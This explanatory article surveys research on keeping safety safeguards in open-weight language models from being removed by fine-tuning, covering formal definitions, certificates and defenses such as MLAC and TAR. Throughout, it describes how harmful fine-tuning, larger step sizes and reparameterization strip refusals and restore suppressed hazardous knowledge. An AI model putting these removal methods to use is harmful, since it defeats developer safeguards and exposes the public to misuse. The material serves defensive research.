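# Cost-bounded tamper resistance of AI model safeguards

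## Why a safeguard does not automatically survive fine-tuning

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard inside an AI model survives deliberate changes to that model. The models are mostly large language models, which produce text by passing an input through billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, and they usually finish with a round of training meant to limit harmful use, for example by making the model refuse to help build a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model, and a little training of the wrong kind can remove that limit. Researchers who work on cost-bounded tamper resistance study how expensive a developer can make this removal.

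Whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the controls a developer gives up by releasing one. A company that runs a model on its own computers can put filters around it, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot recall its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and that model had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Filters that ship with open weights don't help much either, because they are separate software that the user can switch off, so lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

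A safeguard in a model's weights usually takes one of two forms, and *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) covers both. A model with a refusal safeguard could write the harmful answer but declines. A model with a knowledge safeguard has no good answer to give, because the developer has removed or suppressed what it learned about, say, dangerous pathogens. To test refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues alter the weights and then count how often jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying) succeed. To test knowledge, they use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25 percent, the same as guessing.

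The usual way to remove either safeguard is harmful fine-tuning, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) treats as ordinary training with different data. The attacker collects prompts and pairs them with the answers a safe model would withhold. At each step, the training program runs a small batch of these pairs through the model, measures how improbable the answers are under the model (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to make them more probable. The attacker repeats this until the model complies or the computing budget runs out. The same procedure with harmless data teaches a model legal drafting or a new language, which is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

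### A guarantee that does survive

Mathematicians call a property closed under a class of operations if every operation in the class preserves it. For example, evenness is closed under multiplication by whole numbers, because an even number times any whole number is even, but oddness is not, because doubling an odd number gives an even one.

A table of data can be anonymous on its own but stop being anonymous when someone joins it to another table. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees with names, addresses and social security numbers removed. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) recounts how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, identified the governor's records in an attack that cost $20. She bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge and compared it with the release. Six people in Cambridge had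 the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code. Sweeney then sent the governor his own medical records.

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a definition of privacy without this hole. Differential privacy is a requirement on a randomized procedure A that takes in a dataset and releases something computed from it, such as an average plus some random noise. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. In the form now in common use, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

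Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The presence of a person's record can raise the probability of any outcome they might worry about by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A small ε means that the output looks nearly the same with or without them. The δ allows for rare failures and has to be tiny. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives one in a million or less as a sensible size, with an ε of around 1. Lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that builds privacy software, illustrate the danger with a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record, which satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

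The post-processing theorem gives differential privacy its closure property. If A is differentially private, then the result of applying any function g to A's output is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ, as long as g does not itself look at the private data. For any set S of final results, the final result lands in S exactly when A's output lands in the set of outputs that g maps into S. The differential privacy inequality holds for every set of A's outputs, so it holds for this one. The proof does not depend on how hard g is to compute, so the guarantee holds against adversaries of arbitrary computational power, as Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

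Using the private data again counts as a second release, so basic composition applies. If one procedure has privacy parameter ε₁ and another, run independently on the same data, has ε₂, then publishing both outputs has parameter ε₁ + ε₂. This is why people speak of a privacy budget. Steinke compares the total ε to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system.

Fioretto and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 people aged 0 to 100, where one record can move the average age by at most 0.01 years. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 0.02 gives ε = 0.5, and 95 percent of the time the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true one. Suppose an insurer uses the published average in a formula to decide whether to raise a person's premium, and the chance of a raise would be 10 percent without that person's record in the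 data. With the record, the chance is at most e^0.5 × 10 percent, or about 16.5 percent. The same factor applies to any other formula the insurer could use, because the formula is only post-processing. If the data holder publishes a second statistic about the same people, also with ε = 0.5, the total is ε = 1, and the maximum chance of a raise under a formula that uses both figures rises to about 27 percent.

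### Fine-tuning is not post-processing

The corresponding guarantee for a safeguard would be that if model M is safe, then t(M) is safe for every modification t. A developer who could prove this could publish the weights and ignore what people did to them afterwards, much as a statistics office can ignore what people do with differentially private statistics after releasing them.

No model can stay safe under every possible modification, because one possible modification is to replace M's weights with those of an unsafe model. The result is unsafe whatever M was like. Differential privacy survives the same kind of replacement because it limits only what the release reveals. Someone could replace a published average with a patient's medical record, but they would need to have the record already, so they would not have learned it from the release. Safety, as developers use the word for models,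 depends on how the final model behaves, so a model that gives harmful help is unsafe wherever the help came from.

Safety test results also stop applying after milder modifications, because a test measures how one particular set of weights behaves. A test of M does not cover the models a few training steps away from it. The privacy inequality, by contrast, covers whatever an adversary later computes, because it covers every set of outputs in advance.

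The attacker searches among those nearby models. Casper and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior, so a safeguard can fail by accident, but a deliberate attacker chooses t specifically to change the behavior that the safeguard consists of. Training finds such a t automatically, since each step moves the weights toward compliance. A model might keep its safeguard after large random changes to its weights and still lose it after a small change in that one direction.

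Fine-tuning also brings in new data. Post-processing allows this, because g may draw on voter rolls, newspapers or anything else except the private dataset. But a file of harmful questions and answers is analogous to the private dataset, because it contains what the developer trained the model not to produce. A statistics office can keep its records private, whereas a model developer cannot restrict access to every harmful text in the world, and some collections of harmful examples are public because safety researchers use them. What the attacker's data must do depends on the safeguard. If the model lacks a body of knowledge, the attacker needs material that teaches it, although a reminder may be enough if the developer only suppressed the knowledge. A model that merely refuses already has the ability, so the data only has to get it to stop refusing.

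Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a safety-trained model's refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six ordinary safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples each (about 75 updates), and the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 91–100 percent to 0–6 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six, five examples were enough. In *HARC* (2026), which uses different training data and a different test, ordinary safety training on the same model lasted for roughly 160 examples. The number needed therefore depends a good deal on the set-up, but one person could write either set of examples by hand.

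The 100-example attack led to harmful answers as well as fewer refusals. A separate classifier judged 84 to 98 percent of the answers unsafe.

Lee and colleagues also examined the altered models' internal activity, and their findings partly explain the attack's low price. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activity to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the model after the attack. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier still scored the harmful one higher between 75 and 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the model and the layer. So the attack had left the distinction largely in place but broken its connection to refusal. Three base models that had never had safety training represented the distinction almost as well as their safety-trained versions did. If that holds generally, ordinary refusal training adds a fairly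 weak connection between refusal and a distinction the model learns anyway, and that connection is easy to break.

Lee and colleagues tried to protect this connection by locking the lower 18 of Llama's 32 layers, where they had measured the damage, and letting the attacker train only the rest. Nobody could enforce such a lock on open weights, so the experiment fits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. After 100 examples, refusal had again fallen to 0 to 1 percent, and the damage had moved to the upper layers. The lock did not stop the attack, but it did increase the number of examples needed. Without it, five examples were enough to remove refusal, whereas with it the model still refused after ten and had stopped refusing by 25.

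### Safe up to a price

Most researchers working on open-weight safeguards now aim to make them harder to remove. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, and that a defense can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

Unlike differential privacy, a guarantee of tamper resistance must assume a limit on the attacker's resources. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, and give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since that person could train their own model without a safeguard. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* excludes the same attackers and relies on controls on access to computing power to stop them.

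A limit in steps can sound more impressive than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, roughly what Sweeney paid for the voter roll. They are also unsure how much the need to obtain training data would hinder an attacker. A useful bound therefore has to be measured in something scarce for an attacker, and formal definitions differ on what that is and on which modifications count. Whether such costs can be added up and budgeted as ε can is also an open question. The weakened property, which leaves these matters unsettled, is that if M is safe, then t(M) is safe for every modification t that costs less than B.

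## Definitions that replace full closure with a cost bound

To check whether t(M) stays safe for every modification t that costs less than B, an evaluator must specify what counts as safe, which modifications to consider and how to measure their cost. Four papers published between 2023 and 2026 specify these differently, and the same model can pass one definition and fail another badly.

A hypothetical model illustrates the differences. Suppose its developer measures harmfulness as the share of a fixed set of harmful test requests that the model answers usefully, and accepts a score of up to φ = 0.2. An attacker fine-tunes the released model on harmful examples, and its harmfulness is 0.05 after 100 steps, 0.12 after 500 and 0.40 after 1,000. Assume the score rises steadily between these measurements, so it passes 0.2 between steps 500 and 1,000. An attacker starting from random weights would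 need 200,000 steps to reach 0.2.

### No better than starting over

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) defines task blocking as making a model need so much data or computing power to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather train from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. The paper measures how much of a head start the released weights give over random weights, with separate measures for attackers short of data and those short of computing power.

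An attacker who is short of data has a fixed set Dₙ of n training examples and wants the best model that those examples can produce. Let F be the set of adaptation procedures open to the attacker, such as fine-tuning with various settings. Write θ for the released weights and θᵣ for random ones. The head start is then

E_data(θ) = max score(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max score(f(θᵣ, Dₙ)),

where the score is performance on the harmful task and each maximum runs over all procedures f in F. Henderson and colleagues average this difference over several values of n.

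If data is plentiful, even a random model may learn the task eventually, and what the released weights save is computation. Let C(θ, p) be the cost of trying procedures from F, starting at weights θ, until one of them produces a model with performance p. The saving is

E_compute(θ) = C(θᵣ, p) − C(θ, p).

Both measures are positive when the released weights help the attacker, zero when they help no more than random numbers would, and negative when they hinder the attacker. The ideal is therefore zero or less, since the release then adds nothing to what the attacker could already do. In practice, a negative value wouldn't last, because anyone can overwrite the weights with random numbers and start again. If F includes that option, neither measure can fall much below zero.

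The invented model fails by a wide margin. Reaching 0.2 takes between 500 and 1,000 steps from the released weights and 200,000 from random ones, so by the compute measure the attacker saves between 199,000 and 199,500 steps. To reduce that saving to zero, the developer would have to make the attack take 200 to 400 times as many steps. The data measure also requires the score a random model would reach after training on the attacker's examples. If there are too few examples to teach a random model to write sentences, that score is 0, and the head start is at least 0.40 (more if another procedure in F beats the one the attacker used).

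Comparing with random weights suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it isolates what the release adds. But a low value can also mean that the harmful task is easy. Henderson and colleagues had this problem in their own experiment, where they tried to block a model from learning to identify a person's gender from a professional biography. A model with random weights learned this to over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model could barely do better, and the data measure would have been close to zero without any defense. The researchers had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their" before pretraining gave an advantage worth blocking.

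*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a related baseline, under which a simple classifier for the harmful task must be much harder to train on the model's internal features than on the raw input.

### A harmfulness limit that holds for a while

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* drops the comparison with a random model and sets an absolute limit on harmfulness. The developer chooses a way to measure harmfulness, such as a toxicity classifier, and a threshold φ. Write h(t) for the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. The model has strong resistance if h(t) ≤ φ for every t, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance only requires that crossing the threshold take many steps, and the number to report is

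the largest t such that h(s) ≤ φ for every s from 0 to t.

Read literally, the paper's formula for weak resistance defines strong resistance, because it takes the maximum harmfulness over all steps. But the surrounding text makes clear that the developer is meant to maximize the number of steps an attacker needs, so that the attack exceeds the attacker's budget.

The condition has to cover every step up to t because an attacker can save copies of the model during training and keep the most harmful one. Long training on narrow data sometimes damages a model so much that its answers stop making sense, and measured harmfulness then falls. A developer who looked only at the end of the run could report thousands of steps of resistance for a model that had crossed the threshold at step 200.

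The invented model doesn't have strong resistance, since its harmfulness is 0.40 after 1,000 steps. Its weak resistance is at least 500 steps but less than 1,000, so it withstands an attacker who can run only 500 steps but not one who can run 1,000.

The result also depends heavily on φ. With a threshold of 0.1, the same model would have a resistance of between 100 and 500 steps, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would have lasted the whole run. The paper recommends setting φ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. If the invented model started at 0.04, its resistance under that rule would be fewer than 100 steps. The paper mentions a looser standard, which requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. It treats this as an early research goal and doesn't consider meeting it enough to call a model defended.

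A developer could get perfect resistance by releasing a model that produces only noise, but the paper's other conditions rule this out. Stability means that the defended model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone attacks it. Generalization means that a defense built with one set of harmful examples also resists training on a separate set, which is necessary because the developer won't have the attacker's data. The separate set may come from the same domain (other toxic comments, say) or a different one (harmful questions and answers). Trainability means that harmless fine-tuning reaches about the same performance in about the same number of steps as it would on the original model. The paper makes trainability optional because a defense can stop attackers without it, but points out that without it, people with harmless reasons to fine-tune the model would be under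 pressure to undo the defense.

The invented numbers come from one attack with one dataset, so they don't show whether the model meets these other conditions. To find out, its developer would have to run general ability tests before and after adding the defense, repeat the attack with unfamiliar harmful data, and measure how long harmless fine-tuning takes.

A small demonstration in the paper's appendix shows why the conditions must all be met together. It used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5. The average before any attack was 1.22, which was used as φ. The model was given a simple defense and then attacked for 75 steps on 300 harmful examples. Its average harmfulness was still 1.22 afterward, but the answers GPT-4 scored as harmless were strings of words such as "a the the whole of your own". The defended model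 had kept its ability to predict ordinary English text, but it could no longer learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured data.

The paper doesn't claim even weak resistance on this evidence. The attack was short, and the model did learn harmful behavior at learning rates above the one used in the test. (The learning rate, or step size, controls how far each step moves the weights.)

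### Safe on average against a limited attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues define tamper resistance by how a safeguard performs against a set of attacks that someone runs. The developer releases a model with the safeguard and chooses a safety metric where higher is better. Each attack modifies the released weights within a compute limit, such as 500 steps. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety metric is still high after a broad range of strong attacks. A separate capabilities metric must also be high, because overwriting the weights with noise would otherwise satisfy the definition.

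Their main result is an average over the attacks. They ran 26 attacks for biosecurity knowledge, 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, and 5 for refusal. The attacks differ in their training data, step size, number of steps, batch size and optimizer (the rule that turns each measured error into a change of weights), and in whether they change all the weights or only a small added set.

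If safety is one minus harmfulness, the invented model scores 0.88 after 500 steps. That is probably high, although the definition gives no threshold. So a model that gives attackers a head start of more than 199,000 steps can pass this test. Its score would fall to 0.60 after 1,000 steps, but an attacker limited to 500 steps can't reach that point.

Averaging can also hide a successful attack. Suppose the developer runs ten attacks of 500 steps, nine of which leave harmfulness at 0.12 while the tenth raises it to 0.90. The average is 0.198, just under φ. A real attacker has no reason to use an average attack, and anyone can repeat the tenth once it is known. The developer can also lower the average without improving the model by adding weak attacks to the list.

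Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report both the worst result over all attacks and the average over the malicious ones in *TamperBench*, a benchmark for tamper resistance. They treat the worst result as the greatest risk and the average as an indication of how much searching an attacker might have to do before finding an attack that works.

A laboratory can finish checking whether a defense meets the definition by Tamirisa and colleagues, because the definition covers only 26 attacks. Strong resistance, by contrast, covers training runs of any length, and the task-blocking measures take a maximum over every procedure in F, which no one can compute exactly for a large model. But the result applies only to the 26 attacks, and the developers partly shaped that list themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed many of the attacks early in the project and added others that broke intermediate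 versions of the defense. The additions made the test harder, but it still can't show how the finished defense would fare against an attack that nobody on the team thought of.

### Hitting times and certificates

Tests can show that particular attacks fail, but a guarantee requires a proof, which needs a precise description of the attack. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues moved toward such a description by describing resistance as the number of optimization steps needed to fine-tune a model for harmful purposes without degrading its original performance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues turned this step count into a formal definition in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026).

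An attack A, in their sense, is a complete protocol. It fixes which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for choosing step sizes and the way of drawing random batches. Let L(θₜ) be the loss on the attacker's dataset after t updates, so that a low loss means the model finds the harmful answers probable. For a loss threshold c, the hitting time is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t such that the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most c,

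and it is infinite if no such t exists. The expectation averages over the randomness in the attack. An attacker who repeats the run with different random batches may therefore get lucky and finish sooner.

Hitting time is close to weak resistance seen from the attacker's side, since hitting time counts up to the first step that succeeds and weak resistance counts up to the last step that is still safe. The formal definition of hitting time uses loss instead of harmfulness because loss is easier to prove things about. However, loss can fall without harmfulness rising, because a model may assign more probability to the answers in a dataset and still not write good answers of its own. Rosati and colleagues sometimes use an accuracy threshold instead of loss in their experiments.

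A certificate is a number B(θ), calculated from some property of the released model, with a proof that

B(θ) ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a family F.

The proof has to cover a class of models and attack datasets stated in advance. The certificate is attack-relative if the attack family F contains a single attack, and robust if F is larger. In the robust case, the cost bound B can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest attack in F.

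A model with a single weight, which Rosati and colleagues analyze for another purpose, shows how much a certificate depends on the step sizes it covers. The model's output is the weight itself, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the attacker's target. One training step with step size η multiplies the loss by (1 − η)². If the loss starts at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.005, the hitting time is 230 steps with η = 0.01, 22 with η = 0.1, and 1 with η = 1, which reaches the target exactly. A certificate of 230 steps is therefore correct against an attacker who uses only η = 0.01, but a certificate that covers all three step sizes can't be higher than 1, which is no protection.

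Large models are also sensitive to step size. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues attacked a language model defended with Tamirisa and colleagues' method. With a very small step size, the model's accuracy on biosecurity questions rose only from 29 to 31 percent in 510 steps. With a step size ten times larger, it reached about 64 percent in roughly 66 steps. If they had tried only the smaller step size, an attack-relative claim of 500 steps would have looked well supported.

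Attackers can also reparameterize the weights before training, which leaves the model's outputs the same but can change how fast it trains. In October, Rosati and colleagues removed a capability from a small language model and measured how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore it. Recovery took 280 steps without reparameterization and 25 with it, using the same batches of data and the same range of step sizes. Their hitting time counts only the updates after such preparation, so a certificate meant to cover the whole attack has to account for the preparation separately.

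This limits how large B can be in some certificates. If a developer calculates B from a property that reparameterization leaves unchanged, such as the model's outputs, then B is the same for all versions of the model that behave identically, so it can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest-training of those versions.

For the invented model, suppose an attack succeeds when harmfulness first exceeds 0.2. The one attack in the example then has a hitting time of more than 500 steps and at most 1,000. This is a measurement of one attack, so the model has no certificate of either kind. However, the measurement does mean that no certificate for a family that includes this attack can exceed 1,000 steps. If the developer then proves that this attack needs at least 300 steps, that bound is a valid attack-relative certificate. If someone finds another attack in the family that succeeds in 150 steps,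 the attack-relative certificate still holds, but a robust certificate could not exceed 150 steps.

More testing can only lower that maximum. A robust certificate requires an argument that covers all allowed attacks, and most theorems about training speed don't provide one. They prove that training will succeed within a certain number of steps, which limits how long the attacker has to wait, whereas a certificate has to limit how much progress any allowed attack can make in a given number of steps. Rosati and colleagues make this distinction about one of their own theorems, which shows when recovery must be fast and therefore doesn't certify resistance.

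### What the definitions leave open

**The unit of cost.** Henderson and colleagues allow computing cost to be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, the number of settings tried or elapsed time. The later definitions mostly count steps, but the amount of computation in a step depends on the batch size, which the attacker chooses. 500 steps cover 2,000 examples in batches of 4 and 32,000 in batches of 64. The number of steps also doesn't determine how many distinct examples were used. The 75 steps in the Llama 2 demonstration were one pass through 300 examples in batches of 4, but an attacker with only 100 examples could take 75 steps of the same size by going through them three times. In the invented example, 1,000 steps are 0.5% of the 200,000 needed to train from scratch. If each step from scratch used a batch a hundred times larger, as is quite possible in pretraining, the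 share of computation would be closer to 0.005%.

Attackers may also have to search for settings that work. Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 50 trial runs, and Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 for each combination of attack and model. If the invented attack was the best of 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, the attacker ran 50,000 steps in all, a quarter of the number needed to train from scratch. E_compute includes this search, but hitting time includes only the successful run.

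The first attacker has to search for settings that work, but later ones can copy those settings or download the finished model without training anything. A bound on the cost of an attack therefore applies only to the first attacker. Modified models are already being shared. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* reports that a search for "uncensored" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024 returned 267 models. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing power and human effort as ways to measure an attack, and regard the lack of a common measure as one reason test results are hard to compare.

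*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* covers only one family of attacks, supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies the desired answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning and direct editing of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues also consider only supervised fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues point to other changes that can weaken a safeguard, including pruning (deleting some weights), storing the weights at lower precision and merging the model with another. An attacker can make some of these changes without any training, so a bound on the number of training steps, however high, does not limit them.

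The formal definition by Rosati and colleagues allows any family of training procedures, so whoever makes a claim must justify the family they chose. Adding attacks to a family can lower a robust bound but never raise it, which gives claimants an incentive to define the family narrowly.

It is sometimes reasonable to define a bound over a narrow family of attacks. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues separate accidental misuse from attacks by people who are trying to break the safeguard. Someone who fine-tunes a model on customer emails isn't searching for the fastest way to make it harmful. An attack-relative bound for common training settings could be useful to that person, even though a determined attacker would get around it.

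In the first three definitions, the defender decides what counts as harmful. Henderson and colleagues assume that the model's creator can name the harmful task in advance and has data that approximates it, and they accept that this choice reflects the creator's values. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lets the defender choose both the harmfulness measure and φ, and acknowledges that people disagree about what is harmful. Tamirisa and colleagues rely on public tests, whose multiple-choice questions about weapons cover expert knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not itself dangerous. Hitting time involves no concept of harm and would apply equally well to a dataset of recipes, so someone still has to argue that a low loss on the chosen dataset means the model is dangerous.

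The defender's measure can also fail to reflect the attacker's goal. If the hypothetical developer's test set has 100 requests, a harmfulness of 0.12 means the model gives useful answers to twelve of them. An attacker who needed one of those twelve answers has succeeded after 500 steps, even though the model's harmfulness score is still well below the developer's threshold.

**Whether the attacked model must stay useful.** The stability condition and the capabilities metric of Tamirisa and colleagues both apply to the model before the attack, so neither shows how useful it is afterward. The appendix to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that some defenders may want a model to keep working after harmful training, but the Llama 2 model in the demonstration stopped working. A developer who cares only about misuse might be happy with that outcome. It is less attractive if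 a customer's training data accidentally contains some harmful text.

Usefulness also affects what counts as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if it lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 percent. Without this limit, they found, an automatic grader rated some attacked models as very harmful even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous. They use this one test as a stand-in for several. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10 percent or more, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions fell by as much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Rosati and colleagues' formal definition can include a similar limit by counting only attacks that keep the loss of usefulness within a fixed tolerance.

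Such a limit makes a defense look stronger because some attacks no longer count. Suppose the invented model has lost 15 percent of its general ability by the time its harmfulness passes 0.2. The attack succeeds under a 20 percent tolerance but not under a 10 percent one. The 10 percent tolerance makes sense for a threat such as expert help with a weapon, which takes a capable model. It makes less sense for abusive messages, which a somewhat damaged model can still write. Hossain and colleagues accept that an attack does not always need to preserve general ability.

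## Training a model against simulated attacks

Before releasing a model, a developer can run a short harmful fine-tuning attack on a copy of it, measure how well the attack worked, change the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small model in 2023, and Tamirisa and colleagues applied a version of it to an 8-billion-parameter language model in 2024. Both teams wanted harmful training to fail. Several newer methods are designed to let it proceed but make it destroy the model's general ability.

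### Meta-learning

The 2023 and 2024 methods both use meta-learning, which changes a model's weights so that it will perform better after further training, rather than immediately as in ordinary training. Researchers mostly use it to produce models that learn new tasks quickly. The best-known algorithm, MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop copies the current weights and trains the copy on a task for a few steps. The outer loop measures the trained copy's loss, calculates how a small change to the original weights would have affected that loss, and makes a change that would have lowered it. The program then discards the copy and repeats the process from the new weights.

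A defender runs the outer loop in reverse to find starting weights from which harmful training works poorly. In Rosati and colleagues' one-weight model, with the attacker's target at 0, a weight of w gives a loss of ½w². One training step with step size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.9. After that step, the attacker's loss is 0.405 if w started at 1 and 1.62 if it started at 2, so the reversed outer loop pushes w upward.

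The attack takes 22 steps to bring the loss down to 0.005 from w = 1 and 44 steps from w = 10, so starting at a much higher loss only doubles the number of steps. A defender needs a starting point from which the loss stays high over many steps, which a high initial loss doesn't guarantee. The one-weight model has no such point because its loss has the same bowl shape everywhere. The loss of a large network is much less regular, so there may be weights from which harmful training stalls, and the outer loop searches for them.

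### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson and colleagues call their algorithm meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). It works on a model with a shared body and a small output layer, called a head, for each task. The body turns a text into a list of numbers called features, and each head turns the features into an answer for its task. The developer supplies data for a task to keep and a task to block.

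In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the body, together with a head for the harmful task, for K steps. This produces a series of copies with body weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_K. The outer loop tests all of them on a separate batch of harmful-task data. Write H(θₖ) for the attacker's loss after k steps and D(θ) for the original model's loss on the desired task. The outer loop then changes the original weights θ to reduce

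D(θ) − (1/K) · [H(θ₁) + H(θ₂) + … + H(θ_K)].

Because of the minus sign, reducing this quantity raises the attacker's average loss. The D(θ) term keeps the outer loop from doing so by ruining the body.

MLAC also improves the simulated attacker. After each round, it updates the attacker's starting head and step size to reduce the attacker's loss. Otherwise, the body might learn to resist only an attacker with a badly chosen step size.

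Before it calculates H, MLAC calibrates the attacker's outputs by fitting the best linear correction to them. Without this step, a body could look well defended in two-way classification by leading the attacker to a classifier that is wrong 95 percent of the time. Such a classifier has a very high loss, but swapping its two answers makes it right 95 percent of the time, so the body still contains the information.

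The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small version of a language model used mainly to classify text. Henderson and colleagues wanted the model to identify people's professions, but not their gender, from their biographies. They ran MLAC for 50,000 outer steps, then gave each test attacker a limited number of labeled biographies and 50 trial runs to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to train. The attacker could use the whole evaluation set to choose settings, which is more help than a real attacker with so little data would have. The team repeated the search six times with different data and random seeds.

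At every dataset size, the best attack on the MLAC model did about as well as the same attack on a model with random weights. By the paper's own measure, then, starting from the released model saved the attacker almost no data. Simulating 16 steps of an attacker's training was enough to produce this result, although the test attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, adversarial censoring, removes information from the features without simulating any later training, so it is equivalent to MLAC with zero simulated steps (K = 0) and no calibration. It had no visible effect on the attacker's results after fine-tuning. The simulated training therefore seems to have produced the resistance, while calibration improved it only modestly.

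The protected model also learned to classify professions from a few examples better than an ordinary BERT-tiny did. This comparison favors MLAC because the protected model had already been trained on professions. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

The test attackers also took their data from the same collection of biographies that MLAC had used, and they fine-tuned the model much as the simulated attacker did. Henderson and colleagues left related datasets, larger models and other fine-tuning methods to later work. They noted that an attacker could get around the defense by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the pretraining that made the model useful.

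### Scaling up to a language model

Tamirisa and colleagues built on this idea in Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which they applied to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model to retain that safeguard when attacked.

For dangerous knowledge, the initial safeguard is random mapping, which trains the model's internal activity on hazardous text to point in random directions, with a fixed direction for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities. Random mapping cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 27.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back up to 61.6 percent on average.

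The second phase has 750 outer steps for each knowledge domain. In each outer step, the program attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning. For biosecurity, it chooses among six simulated attackers, which combine three arrangements of training data with two learning rates. It then tests the attacked copy on hazardous text that the attacker didn't train on, and changes the original model's weights based on the result.

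**Approximating the gradient.** Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the result of 64 training steps requires tracing its effects through every step, which takes far too much memory for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount Δ to the weights, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. This is a first-order approximation because it ignores how Δ depends on θ.

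In the one-weight model, the attacker's loss after one step is ½(0.9w)². Its exact derivative with respect to the starting weight is 0.81w. The approximation gives 0.9w, which has the right sign and is close in size. After 64 steps, the approximation still has the right sign but is too large by a factor of about 850. With billions of weights, the approximate gradient may also differ somewhat in direction from the exact one, so the justification for using it is that it worked in practice.

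TAR also saves computation by testing the copy at several points during one attack, for example every fourth step. One long attack then also serves as several shorter ones, so TAR doesn't need to run those separately.

**Choosing what to maximize.** MLAC maximized the attacker's own loss. For a language model, this is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because that probability can get arbitrarily close to zero, and maximizing it can make training diverge. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that the model learned to produce a very high loss in the attacker's first few steps and a low one soon afterward, so, as in the one-weight model, a bad start for the attacker did not mean slow progress. The early spike remained a problem even when they capped the loss.

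TAR maximizes entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. Entropy has an upper limit, which the model reaches when it gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. The attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.76, whatever the correct token is. With this loss, the outer loop eventually kept the attacked copy highly uncertain at all 64 steps.

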